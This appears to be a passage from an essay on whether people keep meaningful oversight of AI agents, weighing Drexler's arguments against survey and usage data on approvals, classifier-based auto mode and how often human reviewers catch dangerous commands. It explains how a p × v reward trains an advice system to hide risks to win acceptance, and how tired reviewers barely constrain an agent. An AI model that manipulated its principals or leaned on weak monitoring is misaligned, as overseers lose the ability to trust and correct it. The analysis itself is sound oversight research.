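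Drexler doubts that competition will force people to give up the most important decisions. He accepts that AI will control missile defenses and financial trading, where speed is critical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are less urgent, and people often disagree about what counts as success. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose one in minutes. A strategy can also include very fast responses that people approved in advance, as US nuclear strategy does. Drexler therefore expects leaders to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

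This is a good answer to the argument about speed. It is weaker against Ngo's example of a chief executive who adds nothing to the quality of the decision. Drexler can reply that only people can decide how to weigh earnings against, say, fair treatment of customers. But shareholders who care mainly about earnings may not want to pay for that judgment. Drexler's argument also covers only the few strategic decisions, while an insurer makes millions of small ones that together determine how it treats people.

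Keeping authority also means little if the advice is manipulative. Drexler explains how training could make it so. Suppose a system's reward is the expected result of its advice,

p × v

where p is the probability that the leader accepts a plan and v is what the plan earns if she does. With an honest description, the $30 million pet insurance plan has a 50% chance of acceptance and scores $15 million. A description that hides the risks raises the chance to 90% and the score to $27 million, so training rewards the system for misleading her. If the reward is v alone, both descriptions score $30 million and the system gains nothing by manipulation. Drexler acknowledges that competition may still favor systems whose advice is appealing over systems whose advice is good.

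### How much people still approve

Drexler distinguishes between people participating in AI development, guiding it by setting its objectives, and monitoring it so they can step in when something goes wrong. He argues that guidance and monitoring needn't slow basic AI research, but notes that applications acting directly on the world raise other concerns. The distinction is still useful for interpreting evidence about deployed agents, because participation seems to be declining faster than guidance or monitoring.

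*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 92.5% of deployed agents mainly served people rather than other software, and that people commonly made or verified the final decision. In one example, agents helped nurses with insurance authorizations. But an agent can serve a person without waiting for approval, so the 92.5% figure doesn't measure how many agents had human oversight.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer. It examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be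 least involved in the long workflows where coordination matters most. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the calls without access to any review that took place outside the data. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Anthropic tracked whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from participating in the work to monitoring it. Much of this monitoring was technical. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions were made because the user wanted something different.

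By August 2026, Anthropic had made unattended work the default for most plans. An AI classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, much as Ngo and Carlsmith predicted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests.

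A high approval rate is reasonable if most requests are safe, so the share of dangerous requests that people stop matters more. In an Anthropic study reported by the technology site 9to5Mac, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. After 50 requests, the human rate fell to about 5%. If the two miss commands independently, adding a fresh reviewer to the classifier would raise the share caught from 89% to only 90.5%, and a tired one would raise it to 89.6%. By Carlsmith's standard, such a reviewer barely constrains the system. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. The company still recommends human review for changes to live systems.

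Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight becomes less effective over time. People stop paying attention to repeated requests and gradually lose the skills they would need to step in. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Drexler's leader, choosing quickly from a menu of options, would have the same problems.

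*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell. The autonomy they allowed agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so personal habit may matter more than the risk of the task. The study suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, which would shift people's effort from participation toward guidance.

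Surveys don't show organizations steadily reducing human oversight. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers in which agent use had risen sharply but most organizations still limited agents' autonomy. In a VentureBeat survey in July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents said they allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the share at 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it is hard to reconcile with constant pressure toward less human oversight.

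Other figures suggest that agents' authority is growing faster than firms' ability to monitor them. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do. In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, described in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery controls across most or all of their agents.

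The 41% figure challenges Drexler's prediction most directly, though "material" can cover a large insurance payment as well as a change of strategy. None of these studies shows how often leaders reject an AI system's strategic advice, which would better test whether they still have the authority he expected them to keep.

### What the cost of joining says about incentives

Whether firms have a reason to build planning systems depends on the work as well as on the cost of joining tools.

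| | Routine work | Work that needs planning |
|---|---|---|
| Joining is cheap | A fixed sequence of narrow tools | Services that plan together |
| Joining is expensive | A general system, or people who join the tools | A single agent, or people who do the planning |

Lower integration costs let a firm automate routine work without any planning. But for work that needs planning, they mainly change who sells the planner and how many places there are to inspect it. An insurer that assembles a planner from twenty services still has a planner, and lower integration costs make it cheaper to build.

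The argument about joining costs therefore can't show how much valuable work needs planning. It also can't show that the resulting planner will have strategic awareness, which settling kitchen claims doesn't require. A system may still understand what it could do with more power. Carlsmith points out that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a model understands about its situation. An insurer that uses one general model in every role gets that understanding along with the ability to read invoices. But Carlsmith's definition requires a system to use such knowledge in its plans, and low joining costs give the insurer no reason to want that.

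A firm that wants to automate work without an AI planner can leave the planning to people, but it then has to pay their wages and accept the delays they add. It can also redesign the work so that less of it needs planning.
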